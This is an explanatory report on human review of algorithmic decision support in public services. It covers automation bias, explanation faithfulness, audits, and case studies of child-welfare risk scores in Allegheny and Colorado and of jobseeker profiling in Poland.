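# Human Oversight of Automated Decision Support in Aid and Public Services: Audit, Explanation and Accountability

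## What the human reviewer is asked to do

Aid agencies and public bodies use software to help decide who gets food, cash, housing or a visa, and whom to investigate. In this arrangement, called decision support, the software scores, ranks or summarises cases, or recommends an outcome, and a person then formally decides. The reviewer is the caseworker, official or aid worker who must accept, change or reject the recommendation, and an override is a decision that departs from it. Agencies usually present the reviewer as the safeguard against the software's mistakes, and some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, now require human oversight of high-risk systems.

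In an invented case, a family of five applies for monthly cash assistance. A formula turns the answers on their form into a need score of 48, and the programme pays families who score 50 or more. The official's screen displays the score, a recommendation to reject and a button to confirm it. She has forty files to clear that day, which leaves about ten minutes for each. She can confirm with one click, but must write a justification to override the recommendation. The form lists a grown son as an earner but, according to a note from the front desk, he moved out last month. She cannot tell from the screen whether his leaving would raise the score by at least the two points the family needs to qualify.

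Under full automation, the rejection would take effect without anyone looking at it. A selection tool only chooses whom officials will examine. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, used one from 2015 to 2020 to sort visa applicants into three levels of risk, partly by nationality, and officers looked more closely at people with worse ratings. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, recounts how a migrants' rights group and a law firm challenged the tool as discriminatory. The ministry answered that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them", then dropped it in August 2020 before a court could hear the case. The ministry may have been right about who decided each application, but officers who search one group's papers more closely will tend to find more reasons to refuse that group.

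The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gave a more careful answer in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), when the government asked about software that picks tax returns for manual checking. The authority wrote that picking a return is a decision and so is leaving one alone, because software that marks 1 per cent of people as risky also profiles the other 99 per cent as low-risk. An ordinary check that takes a little of someone's time does not normally count as a serious effect, but a higher chance of grave consequences can, as can effects that recur or follow the person into other contexts. The Dutch arrangement also mixes full automation with human review, since the returns that the software picks go to an official and the rest are assessed entirely automatically.

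Decision support can become full automation without any change to the software. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, argues that a process is in effect automated when a reviewer accepts an output mainly because a system produced it. The EDPS therefore advises organisations to presume automation wherever reviewers rely heavily on recommendations.

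### Discretion, and why rules do not remove it

The case for keeping an official in the process predates automated decision software. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) studied public employees, such as teachers, police officers, social workers and judges, who deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion over benefits and penalties. He called them street-level bureaucrats and argued that their decisions, added together, are the policy that citizens actually experience. He also argued that attempts to remove discretion from these jobs keep failing and that adding rules helps little. American welfare regulations were so long and changed so often that staff could only apply them selectively. Many situations are too complicated for written instructions, and others call for a response to the particular person, because the public wants agencies to be impartial but also to allow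 for special circumstances.

The departed son is a small example of this. A formula that counts earners works for most households but gives the wrong result for one whose earner left after the interview. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) formalise the general point in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, using a jobseeker as their example. The algorithm takes recorded features X, such as age and care duties, and computes a prediction P, such as the chance of finding work within three months. From P it derives a recommended treatment T̃, perhaps a training course. The official then chooses the treatment T that the person actually gets, and may draw on H, everything about the person that X leaves out. Much of a reviewer's value comes from knowing some of H. A reviewer who knows only X, and reads it no better than the algorithm does, can improve on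 the recommendation only by luck.

H also contains things like race and gender, which the law may keep out of the model and which an official can act on without noticing. In a case Lipsky describes, the Boston Housing Authority adopted a rule in December 1968 that was meant to integrate its housing projects racially. Staff would offer applicants places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates, and anyone who refused would go to the bottom of the waiting list. Many staff wanted to go on serving their traditional clientele of elderly, poor white tenants. They stretched the provisions for exceptions, told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies, and found those applicants' files while others stayed lost. The plan failed, partly because the office was so overloaded that nobody could supervise how staff handled applications.

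So discretion can protect a family from a bad rule, but it can also let an official's prejudice override a good one. It also complicates the choice of software. Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that whoever selects the algorithm can choose the wrong one if they ignore how frontline officials will use it, even if those officials may change only a limited share of its recommendations. Testing the algorithm alone is therefore not enough to evaluate an agency's decisions.

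### Four tasks under one name

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when necessary. It separates real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight of how the system behaves over time. Combining these distinctions gives four tasks with different requirements: noticing an error in a case, correcting it, noticing a pattern across cases, and stopping the system.

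Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) name four conditions for effective oversight in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. The reviewer needs the power to change the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control (which includes being able to keep their attention on the work), and intentions that fit the role. The paper does not list competence as a condition, but it regards a person without it as unlikely to meet the other four. Time pressure can undermine the reviewer's knowledge and, in extreme cases, their power to act.

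To notice an error in a case, the official needs information from outside the score. She needs the family's answers and something to compare them with, such as the front-desk note. She also needs enough time to read both and enough experience of households to see why an earner's departure matters, but hardly any authority. People do this badly while believing they do it well. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in ways that did not show. Participants were often highly confident while missing the hidden defects. They ran generic checks that could not have exposed the fault, or misread the evidence when they had it. Programming is very different from welfare work, but officials may do even worse, because a programmer can at least run the code.

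To correct an error, a reviewer needs authority that she can use in practice. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", controls that seem to influence the system but make no real difference. They also note that a reviewer who must file a report after each override, and who doubts that she could defend the override, may leave a result she thinks is wrong. For every file, the official in the invented case finds it easier to accept the result than to override it. She also needs to know the right answer, which may mean phoning the family, and ten minutes will not always be enough for that. A third button, to hold the case or pass it to a colleague, would help her more than extra detail about the score.

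It is close to impossible for one reviewer working alone to notice a pattern of errors. Suppose the formula wrongly rejects 8 per cent of qualifying families in one district and 2 per cent elsewhere. An unusually good reviewer sees twenty qualifying families from that district and catches every mistake. The chance that she finds exactly one is about 33 per cent. If the twenty families came from elsewhere, the chance would be about 27 per cent, so finding one mistake is almost no evidence that the district is different. Detecting the pattern requires weeks or months of pooled records from many reviewers, and someone with the statistical skill to compare groups.

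Reviewers seldom have the authority to stop the system. In a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist can overrule the software on one scan, but the clinical lead decides whether to suspend it for a whole class of patients. Someone must also know how to do the work while the software is suspended. But knowledge achieves little without the authority to act on it. When England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Naming more overseers can also fail, because each may leave the problem to the other. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they documented the roles in a hiring process with two designated overseers.

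### Following advice too readily, or only when it suits

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it enough. A reviewer with this bias acts on wrong advice, or misses a problem because no warning appeared. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI tool. Their accuracy dropped significantly when the suggestion was wrong, and experienced readers were affected too. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports earlier findings that complex tasks and time pressure may make the bias worse. Most benefit offices work under both conditions. The paper contrasts automation bias with algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer human judgement even when the evidence favours the algorithm.

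Automation bias has better explanations than laziness. Sterz and colleagues note that it is rational to turn to other work when a system is nearly always right, and that people learn to be careless after a long run without bad consequences. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, an opinion article that draws on his own experiments, Spatola (2026) adds that tools that give direct answers were associated with growing reliance over time. When those tools later gave wrong guidance, people missed even obvious errors.

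How often reviewers agree with the software is a weak measure of how well they oversee it. According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. Officers could reach that figure by approving recommendations without scrutiny or by carefully reviewing a tool that is usually right. If ten of 100 yes-or-no recommendations are wrong and a reviewer overrides five, agreement is 95 per cent whichever five they choose. Overriding five wrong recommendations leaves five errors, while overriding five right ones raises the total to fifteen. Error recovery, the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer replaces with the right answer, is a more informative measure because it is 50 per cent in the first case and zero in the second. The aim is appropriate reliance,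 which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

Selective adherence is following advice when it matches what one already believed and ignoring it otherwise. An official who suspects that displaced families exaggerate their hardship might confirm every low score these families receive, then look for reasons to override the same score when a local family gets it. Her overrides might even look like healthy independence. The Boston housing staff treated their rule in much this way. Slowing the official down, a common suggestion for automation bias, could give her more time to find reasons for the decision she already prefers.

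### Explanations that fit and explanations that are true

A common remedy for both habits is to give the reviewer an explanation, meaning any information about why the system produced its output. An explanation given as stated reasons is called a rationale. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what actually produced the output. It is easy to confuse with explanatory coherence, which is how well the reasons fit one another and the known evidence, whether or not they are faithful.

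The screen could also show a rationale for the family's score of 48: the household owns a motorbike, lives behind brick walls and buys phone credit every week, all of which suggests a steady income. Each statement is true. But when an analyst reruns the formula with different answers, reversing all three entries raises the score only to 49. Taking the son off the form raises it to 51, enough to qualify, and changing only the family's district raises it to 57. The rationale is coherent but unfaithful, because the facts it cites barely affect the score. It is also harmful, because an official who believed it would dismiss the front-desk note as irrelevant and have no reason to consider the district.

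A faithful explanation might have read "district code 14: minus nine points". That looks arbitrary and persuades nobody, but it gives the official something to question. The rejection could still be wrong even if the explanation were faithful, because the formula might rely on an old form or a bad survey. The EDPS warns that seemingly coherent explanations can legitimise flawed or biased models, and the invented rationale does so even though it contains no false statements about the family.

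### Checking a case and checking a system

The analyst could rerun the formula only because somebody had kept it. A decision is auditable if someone else has enough records and access to test it afterwards. In this family's case, an auditor would need the form, the front-desk note, the version of the formula in use that day, the rationale shown on the screen, and a record of what the official did and why.

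A case audit uses those records to check one recommendation about one person or household. Here it would find the son, correct the entry and reverse the rejection. It might well leave the district adjustment unchanged, because the formula applied it exactly as its designers intended. A system audit, which checks a system's errors and effects across many cases, would examine whether that adjustment is justified. It counts exclusion errors, in which the programme leaves out someone who qualifies, and inclusion errors, in which it includes someone who does not, and compares their rates between groups. It can also expose selective adherence by comparing how often reviewers override the same score for different kinds of family. Even a formula with a low error rate gets some cases wrong, so a good system audit result does not help a household whose form contains a mistake.

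Agencies with large caseloads often have people review a sample of the decisions. The EDPS accepts this as practical but warns that the review comes after the decision has taken effect, and that people outside the sample may live with undetected errors. It recommends samples that represent different groups, and closer checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

Accountability adds to all this someone who must explain the decision, face judgement on it and bear the consequences if it was wrong.

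## Child-protection risk scores in the United States: staff who keep their own judgement

Child-protection agencies in the United States answer about four million calls a year alleging abuse or neglect. They cannot visit every family, so staff must decide within minutes whether to send an investigator (Grimon and Mills 2026, *Better Together*). A visit can protect a child from serious injury, but it can also frighten a family that has done nothing wrong, and a few visits end with the agency taking the child into foster care. Some counties give these staff a risk score from 1 to 20. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the first such tool in August 2016, and counties in Colorado later adopted similar ones. Researchers have since recorded staff using the scores, analysed their past decisions and run two randomised trials.

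### How welfare records become a score

The tool that Grimon and Mills studied, in one of Colorado's largest counties, predicts whether the agency will remove a child from home within two years of a call. Its developers trained it on about 500,000 records from 2010 to 2014, each covering one child in one referral, which is the agency's word for a reported case. A record holds several hundred features, such as the household's earlier contact with child protection, and shows whether a removal followed. A logistic regression turns the features x₁, x₂ and so on into a probability p:

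p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)))

The fitting procedure chooses weights b that match past removals well, subject to a penalty that grows with the total size of the weights. Statisticians call this regularisation. The version used here, the lasso, sets the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero, which removes those features from the formula. The software then sorts children by p into twenty bands and displays the band number.

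The chance of removal rose more steeply towards the top of the scale. It was below 0.5 per cent at a score of 1, 14 per cent at a score of 15 and 48 per cent at a score of 20, so even in the top band most children stayed at home. Given one child whom the agency later removed and one whom it did not, the tool ranks the removed child higher about 76 per cent of the time.

Most of that predictive power comes from the household's history with child protection. The model leaves out race, ethnicity and disability, and it cannot use the caller's account, which never reaches the servers that calculate the score. Allegheny County's original tool instead combined a model that predicted removal with one that predicted a further referral, and displayed the highest score that either model gave to any child in the case.

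### Removal is not the same as danger

The developers chose removal because it is one of the firmer signs of severe concern in an agency's own records. Evidence from outside those records gives the choice some support. In the Colorado county, children with higher scores later had more hospital visits of kinds that doctors associate with maltreatment. The score therefore contains real information about harm, but a reviewer cannot tell from it whether the current call justifies a visit to the family.

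A child with no welfare history may get a low score even when the caller clearly describes sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate. Another child with a long history may get a high score even when the new allegation does not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect. The score also predicts removal, which the agency itself carries out. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) quotes an Allegheny County worker who saw that this is circular, since the agency's involvement raises the risk of removal when nobody else can remove a child.

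High risk does not guarantee that a visit will help, either. Suppose a visit would cut one child's chance of serious injury from 30 to 29 per cent, because an investigator went last month and the agency already knows the family. For another child, it would cut the chance from 10 to 4 per cent. An agency that can make only one more visit should choose the second child, despite the lower risk. Earlier visits are common enough, since investigators had visited 30 per cent of the Colorado county's top-scoring children in the previous year. Many families also need help that an investigator cannot give. Allegheny County receives 15,000 calls of concern about children each year, and many of them reflect a need such as housing rather than abuse, according to its human services plan (Allegheny County, 2025).

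### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills ran their trial from November 2020 to March 2022, with 4,681 children in 2,832 referrals. A random draw at a household's first referral in the trial determined whether staff could see its score, then and in any later referral. Three or four teams of about five people met each weekday morning. One member looked up records while another took notes, and somebody read out the caller's account in full. If a score was available, one person, usually the supervisor, then opened the tool and read the score to the others. The team talked until everyone agreed on a decision. Managers encouraged staff to consult the score but did not require it, and a score appears in the notes for at least 73 per cent of the cases where staff could have seen one.

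The researchers measured children's outcomes using statewide hospital records, which the tool's developers did not have. Children whose scores were available had 21 per cent fewer admissions for injury, a fall of 0.034 per child from an average of 0.166. The p-value was 0.068, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 7 per cent of the time if the scores had no effect. An index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). All six components fell, but none significantly at the usual 5 per cent level.

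The researchers had registered the six outcomes in advance but not the method of combining them into an index, which weakens the result somewhat. Other methods gave similar results, the weakest with a p-value of 0.100. The most striking figure, a 60 per cent drop in the number of children in the worst 1 per cent of the index (about twenty fewer children), comes from an analysis they had not registered. The trial detected no change in removals or repeat reports, although it was too small to detect even a large change in removals.

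Staff investigated about 30 per cent of cases with or without the tool, and seeing a high score did not make them more likely to investigate. Any benefit must therefore have come from choosing different families, and there is some evidence that it did. Among children whom the teams chose not to investigate, those whose scores had been available came to less harm later, though the difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Investigators also found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited when teams had a score, compared with 6 per cent when they did not.

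Grimon and Mills suggest that the score spared teams from searching through a family's history and let them focus more on what had changed. When teams had a score, their notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody and 4.3 points more likely to use words about timing, such as "new" or "prior". Nearly all the reduction in harm came from complicated cases, such as those where the discussion was long or the team noted that something was unclear. The discussions changed only subtly, though. A classifier that used the notes to predict whether a team had a score reached 0.55 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5.

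The results for particular groups are much less certain. The extra harm suffered by Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children shrank by 50 to 80 per cent, but none of those reductions is statistically distinguishable from zero. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant joint test, which the authors later traced to a software error. The authors also found that staff without the tool investigated low-scoring Black children 60 percentage points more often than other low-scoring children, and that the gap largely closed when staff could see the score. But only 170 children in the sample were Black, and the groups in that comparison could be as small as 23.

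### Would the algorithm have done better alone?

The law did not allow a trial group in which the algorithm made the decisions, so Grimon and Mills estimated how it would have performed. They took the children whose scores staff could not see, ranked them by score, and assumed that the agency had investigated the top 30 per cent.

The researchers used what actually happened to the child where staff had made the same choice as this rule. Where staff had investigated and the rule would not have, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without a visit, which favours the algorithm. They tried a range of values for how much a visit helps where the rule would have investigated and staff had not. Even with the assumption that favours the algorithm, children fared slightly better when staff decided with the score than they would have under the algorithm alone, unless a visit helped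 implausibly much. The difference was not statistically significant.

The paper's abstract states that people and algorithm together would outperform automation in both efficiency and equity. The difference in efficiency was not statistically significant, and the estimate favoured the algorithm. The evidence on equity is firmer. Using the algorithm alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than staff investigated without it, with no sign that this would have protected them better.

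Investigating top-scoring children by default, a softer form of automation, would probably have added little. When staff worked without the tool, the children scoring 20 whom they did not investigate later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. With the tool, the figure was 0.1, so staff seem to have caught most of the worst cases without needing a default.

The trial has close ties to the tool's developers. Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics built the tool, and the centre also supplied the scores and random assignments for the trial. The study is part of a wider research programme that Vaithianathan leads with Emily Putnam-Hornstein. Grimon and Mills disclose these ties. The hospital data came from elsewhere, which limits how far the connection could have shaped the result, but a repeat by an unconnected team would still be valuable.

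### Recorded meetings in Douglas County

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), who had no part in building the tools, studied much more closely how staff used one. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, they transcribed 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, soon after the county introduced a similar score. The teams discussed 207 referrals, for about twelve minutes each on average. The county had randomly chosen which teams could see scores, so only some of the discussions involved one. Teams with access were told to discuss the case and reach a first view before opening the score, and then to take it into account.

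When the score agreed with a team's judgement, the team moved on, and nobody in the transcripts questioned it. One caseworker said that if the score supports your decision, "you're good". The teams made little use of scores in the middle of the scale. One caseworker called 12 "a very neutral number" and admitted to not knowing what it meant. The screen also showed the chance of removal at each score, but the teams talked only about the score.

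When staff disagreed with the score, they usually explained why they thought the tool was wrong. Some explanations were sound. One caseworker pointed out that a child with a fresh injury would score 1 if the family had no history, because the tool did not use information from the current report. Other explanations were guesses, some of them mistaken. Staff assumed that a parent's criminal record would raise the score, but this tool did not use criminal records. In one case of suspected neglect with a score of 19, the team decided against an investigation. A caseworker argued that the boy was not malnourished, had soap to wash with, and had eventually made it home from school.

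This looks very much like selective adherence, although a team that has just read the caller's account often has good reason to discount a score calculated without it. The transcripts do not record what happened to the children afterwards, so it is impossible to tell from them which dismissals were mistakes. Staff may also have behaved differently because they knew researchers were recording them and because the tool was new.

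Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, then saw a score of 16 and reconsidered cuts that nobody had been able to explain. In the other, the team had set aside an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, they alerted the colleagues handling that case and proposed a joint investigation.

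The randomised trial in Douglas County, by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman, also found modest effects. Grimon and Mills summarise them as slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates. According to Eiermann and colleagues, staff with scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases but no more likely to investigate low-risk ones. The trial could not show whether children were better off. The pandemic disrupted it, and families could switch groups when they were reported again, which blurred the comparison.

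The two counties' results can both be right. Investigation rates did not rise with the score in either county, so staff were not simply following it. Eiermann and colleagues counted decisions that changed after the score appeared, which would miss cases where the score led a team to ask a better question before deciding. Timing may explain part of the difference. Teams in the Grimon and Mills trial saw the score after hearing the call but before settling on an answer, whereas the Douglab County teams had already settled on one and may have been reluctant to change it. Neither trial varied the timing, so this remains a guess. The scores may also do little in either county, and the Grimon and Mills result, with a p-value of 0.046, may be partly due to chance.

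### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The Colorado studies do not show whether staff notice miscalculated scores, but an accidental fault in Allegheny County's tool provided evidence on this. After the tool's launch in 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so it displayed miscalculated scores, most of them only slightly off. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares the scores staff saw with recalculated ones for 11,802 referrals and examines how staff responded.

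Staff caught many of the scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 per cent of the rest. The findings supported their judgement, as investigators opened a welfare case for more than half of the underestimated referrals they looked into and for 15 per cent of the others.

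Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. A removal score of 18 or more put a "mandatory screen-in" label on the case, which a supervisor could override. Staff investigated 66 per cent of the cases with this label, far below the near-total acceptance in Poland's jobseeker profiling. When the label was there only because of the fault, they investigated 57 per cent, so they had some sense that something was wrong but still investigated most of these families. These figures do not exactly measure how often staff corrected errors, because a correctly calculated score can also point to the wrong decision.

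The paper attributes much of this success to information outside the score. Staff could see the family's real history in the county's records, which the faulty queries had turned into zeros, and they had also heard the call. In the notation of Tschiatschek and colleagues, the records give staff a second copy of X (the recorded features), which is enough to catch a software fault, while the call supplies some of H (what X leaves out).

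Kawakami and colleagues saw staff routinely use information that the tool lacked. In one case, staff overrode a high score because the tool had counted the record of a father who was in prison and had no contact with the child. In another, a low score took no account of a relative who was visiting the child and whose behaviour worried the caller. Staff also discounted strings of reports that separated parents had made about each other during custody disputes. Grimon and Mills think that their tool helped partly because its designers had kept it narrow, so staff knew what they could add. That advantage may not last. Eiermann and colleagues note that newer AI tools can analyse written descriptions of allegations and families, which would leave reviewers with less information to add.

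Experience probably helped as well, because the staff who caught the faulty scores had learned to read the raw records before the tool existed. When Kawakami and colleagues visited the county some years later, four of the nine call screeners they met had never done the job without it. The tool also gave no reasons for its scores. A list of inputs might have exposed the false zeros, or it might have reassured staff so much that they stopped opening the records. Experiments on explanation formats can test for this risk.

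### Learning the score by guessing

Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County. The county published a lot about the tool but told its own staff very little, because managers feared that staff would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted. So staff worked out for themselves how the tool behaved. They bet informally on what a score would be before running the tool. Some ran it without a particular family member, then added that person and compared the results.

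Staff understood much about the score correctly, including that repeated referrals raise it. But they also believed that reports listing more people score higher, when having more children on a report lowers the score. One supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs. Misunderstanding the score affects decisions, because staff used their theories about it to judge when it was too high. For example, a screener might discount a high score because they think the family's many children raised it, when the children actually lowered it.

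Some staff followed the score without believing it. Supervisors had to justify overriding a mandatory label in writing, and at monthly meetings an analytics team reviewed how often they did so. Staff did not know how many overrides were too many, but some sensed a limit and followed scores against their own judgement. One call screener told the researchers that the score had never changed her recommendation. They then watched her switch from recommending no investigation to recommending one after she saw a high score. She said "I have to recommend it", although the score was below the mandatory level. Interviews alone would have missed this, and they probably understate the tool's influence.

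The justification form was also meant to collect feedback on bad scores. Staff who used it either heard nothing or received an explanation of why the score was right, and several gave up. Any audit of the system therefore lost reports from the people most likely to notice a recurring error. All four supervisors, however, said the tool helped when they were unsure, and one screener valued it as a check on her own reaction to things like a dirty house. As in Douglas County, staff largely ignored the middle scores.

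### Race, and what staff changed

Cheng and colleagues argued in a 2022 study that Allegheny County's staff reduced racial disparities in the tool's recommendations. The county then told them that their data contained errors and sent corrected data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran all the analyses on the corrected data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The table gives the share of referred children whom the agency investigated, or would have investigated, where staff had a choice.

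| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

Staff using the tool produced a much smaller racial gap than the tool would have produced alone, but not a much smaller one than staff produced before they had it. In practice, the tool therefore did little to help or harm racial equality. The hypothetical row is also calculated as if the agency would investigate every child the tool rated high-risk. That would be 58 per cent of all the children, more than staff investigated, which may explain some of the larger gap.

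The corrected data also reversed a result about accuracy. The tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than staff using it in the original analysis, but 2 points less accurate in the new one. Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any conclusion about which is more accurate. They also doubt that the comparison is fair, because it judges staff by how well they predicted the tool's targets, which is not what staff were trying to do.

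### Critics, replies and present use

Some objections would apply even if the scores were accurate. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) summarises the argument by Gerchick and colleagues that Allegheny County's tool makes families "risky by association" because it combines scores across a household. An Allegheny call screener made the same point to Kawakami and colleagues. She said her niece, whose three children have three different fathers, was a good mother but would surely get a high score if anyone ever called about her. Gerchick and colleagues also argue that the developers' design choices are policy choices that escape democratic oversight.

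A related worry is that public records hold more information about families who depend on public services than about families who pay for private help. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights organisation, has criticised the Allegheny tool in an article about policy hidden in an algorithm. A local site, *Allegheny County DHS Decisions & Policies Regarding Rights, Services and Protections*, lists that article with Associated Press reports on scrutiny by the US Justice Department and on whether the tool may flag parents with disabilities.

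Families' views are more mixed. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* describes a study by Brown and colleagues in which a general distrust of the child welfare system partly influenced how people in affected communities judged such tools. A better model would not remove that distrust. People also cared about whether and how agencies would tell caseworkers and families about the risk. However, *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) cites research in which families and workers saw considerable benefit in some proposed uses.

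Allegheny County's main reply is that it invited scrutiny. Its public page about the system, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, lists a process evaluation, an impact evaluation by a Stanford researcher and an ethical review by Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill. Dare and Gambrill found the tool ethically appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier approaches. That argument is reasonable, but it does not answer the complaint about household scoring. According to Kawakami and colleagues, the county also stopped using public welfare records in the model in November 2018, which removed one way that asking for help could raise a family's score.

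Los Angeles County and Illinois shut down their predictive programmes, and Oregon followed in June 2022. A 2021 ACLU survey found that 26 states had considered using predictive analytics in child welfare and that 11 were using it.

Allegheny County still described its tool as in use at the end of October 2026. The county's page defines the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". Another version of the county's page describes the score as a prediction of future involvement in child welfare, which is closer to researchers' accounts of the model. A new call screener who reads only the first definition could easily mistake a score of 20 for a forecast of injury.

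## Jobseeker profiling in Poland and asylum tools in Britain: when agreeing is easier

In Allegheny County, supervisors had to justify an override in writing only when the score carried a mandatory label. Poland's job centres had a broader version of this rule. From 2014 to 2019, software sorted unemployed people into three groups, and clerks had to justify changing the result but not accepting it.

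### How Poland sorted the unemployed

Work on the system began in 2012, when unemployment in Poland had reached 13.4 per cent and job centres had little to offer. In the previous year, fewer than 13 per cent of registered people had received active help, such as training or a subsidised job. About 90 per cent belonged to groups with legal priority for this help, so in practice the staff chose who got it. The labour ministry had no direct authority over the job centres. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, argue that the ministry introduced profiling partly to regain control over these choices.

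The questionnaire had 24 questions. The software answered eight from the person's record, including age, gender and education, and the clerk filled in the other sixteen during an interview. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article on the system's abolition, reports that the questions sounded open-ended but the clerk had to pick each answer from a list. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the ministry advised clerks to hide the questionnaire and the answer options from the interviewee to prevent cheating. Someone whose situation fitted none of the 22 answers therefore could not tell that the clerk had picked a poor match.

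Each answer earned between 0 and 8 points, with more points for people who seemed harder to employ. The software added the points into two totals, "distance from the labour market" and "readiness to enter or return to the labour market", applied coefficients to them and compared the results with fixed cut-offs. The table shows the help available to each profile, the share of people the ministry meant to place there and the share AlgorithmWatch reports.

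| Profile | Help available | Planned share | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Job placement, and some other services if justified | 20% | 2–5% |
| II | The full range, as far as money allowed | 60% | About two-thirds |
| III | A few special programmes, rarely available | 20% | About 30% |

The law required a profile to suit the person's needs. But Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that the ministry had adjusted the formula until it produced the planned shares on pilot data, without statistically analysing people's needs or their chances of finding work. It later changed the target to 15, 70 and 15 per cent without telling the public. Some of the scoring also conflicted with other laws. In its handbook, the ministry treated willingness to work without a contract as a good answer to a question about what people would do to improve their chances, although the Labour Code requires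 a written contract. A clerk could check every answer in a file without discovering any of these problems.

### What a low override rate can show

Accounts of the Polish system often quote an override rate of 0.58 per cent. AlgorithmWatch, using early statistics, puts it at just under 1 per cent. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur put corrections below 4 per cent, citing *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022). Together, these figures suggest that clerks changed fewer than 4 per cent of profiles, and probably fewer than 1 per cent early on.

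Clerks mostly lacked the time to consider profiles in detail, according to AlgorithmWatch, but they also feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a change. Both reasons suggest weak review. As with the Spanish police and VioGén, the rate alone does not prove it. But every corrected mistake is also an override, which sets a limit:

error recovery ≤ override rate ÷ error rate

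If clerks change 1 per cent of profiles, they may be catching every mistake when 1 per cent of profiles are wrong, but at most a tenth of the mistakes when 10 per cent are wrong.

Nobody measured the error rate in Poland, but the ministry's change of target allows a rough estimate. The ministry expected the change to affect the profiles of more than 10 per cent of the unemployed, though their needs had not changed. If each person had one right profile, at least one of the two versions was wrong about each of these people, so one version must have misclassified at least 5 per cent of all the unemployed. Clerks who changed 1 per cent of that version's profiles could have corrected at most a fifth of its mistakes, while clerks who changed 4 per cent could have corrected at most four-fifths, so the limit depends heavily on which override rate is right. The estimate fails for anyone whom two profiles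 would have suited equally well.

The count of overrides also misses changes that clerks made earlier in the process. Some chose answers that would produce the profile they wanted, which the records would show as agreement with the software. A national average hides differences between offices. In many places the computer in effect made the decision, while in others staff used the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted it to what the unemployed person hoped for.

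The most useful extra evidence would come from having a clerk who had not seen the first profile interview a random sample of people again. This would give an estimate of the error rate and show which mistakes the first clerk had caught. A log of answers that clerks changed before confirming a profile would show the hidden overrides. It would also help to know whether open overrides mostly moved people towards help or away from it. Records of who later found work would be harder to interpret, because the profile determined what help people received.

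In the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that it was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, since single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the third profile. Panoptykon, a digital rights foundation, went to court to obtain the questions and scoring rules, then published them. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament should have specified in the statute which personal data the tool could use, rather than leaving this to a ministerial regulation. Because of this procedural fault, the government decided to abolish profiling by December 2019.

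### What a letter from the Swedish employment service explains

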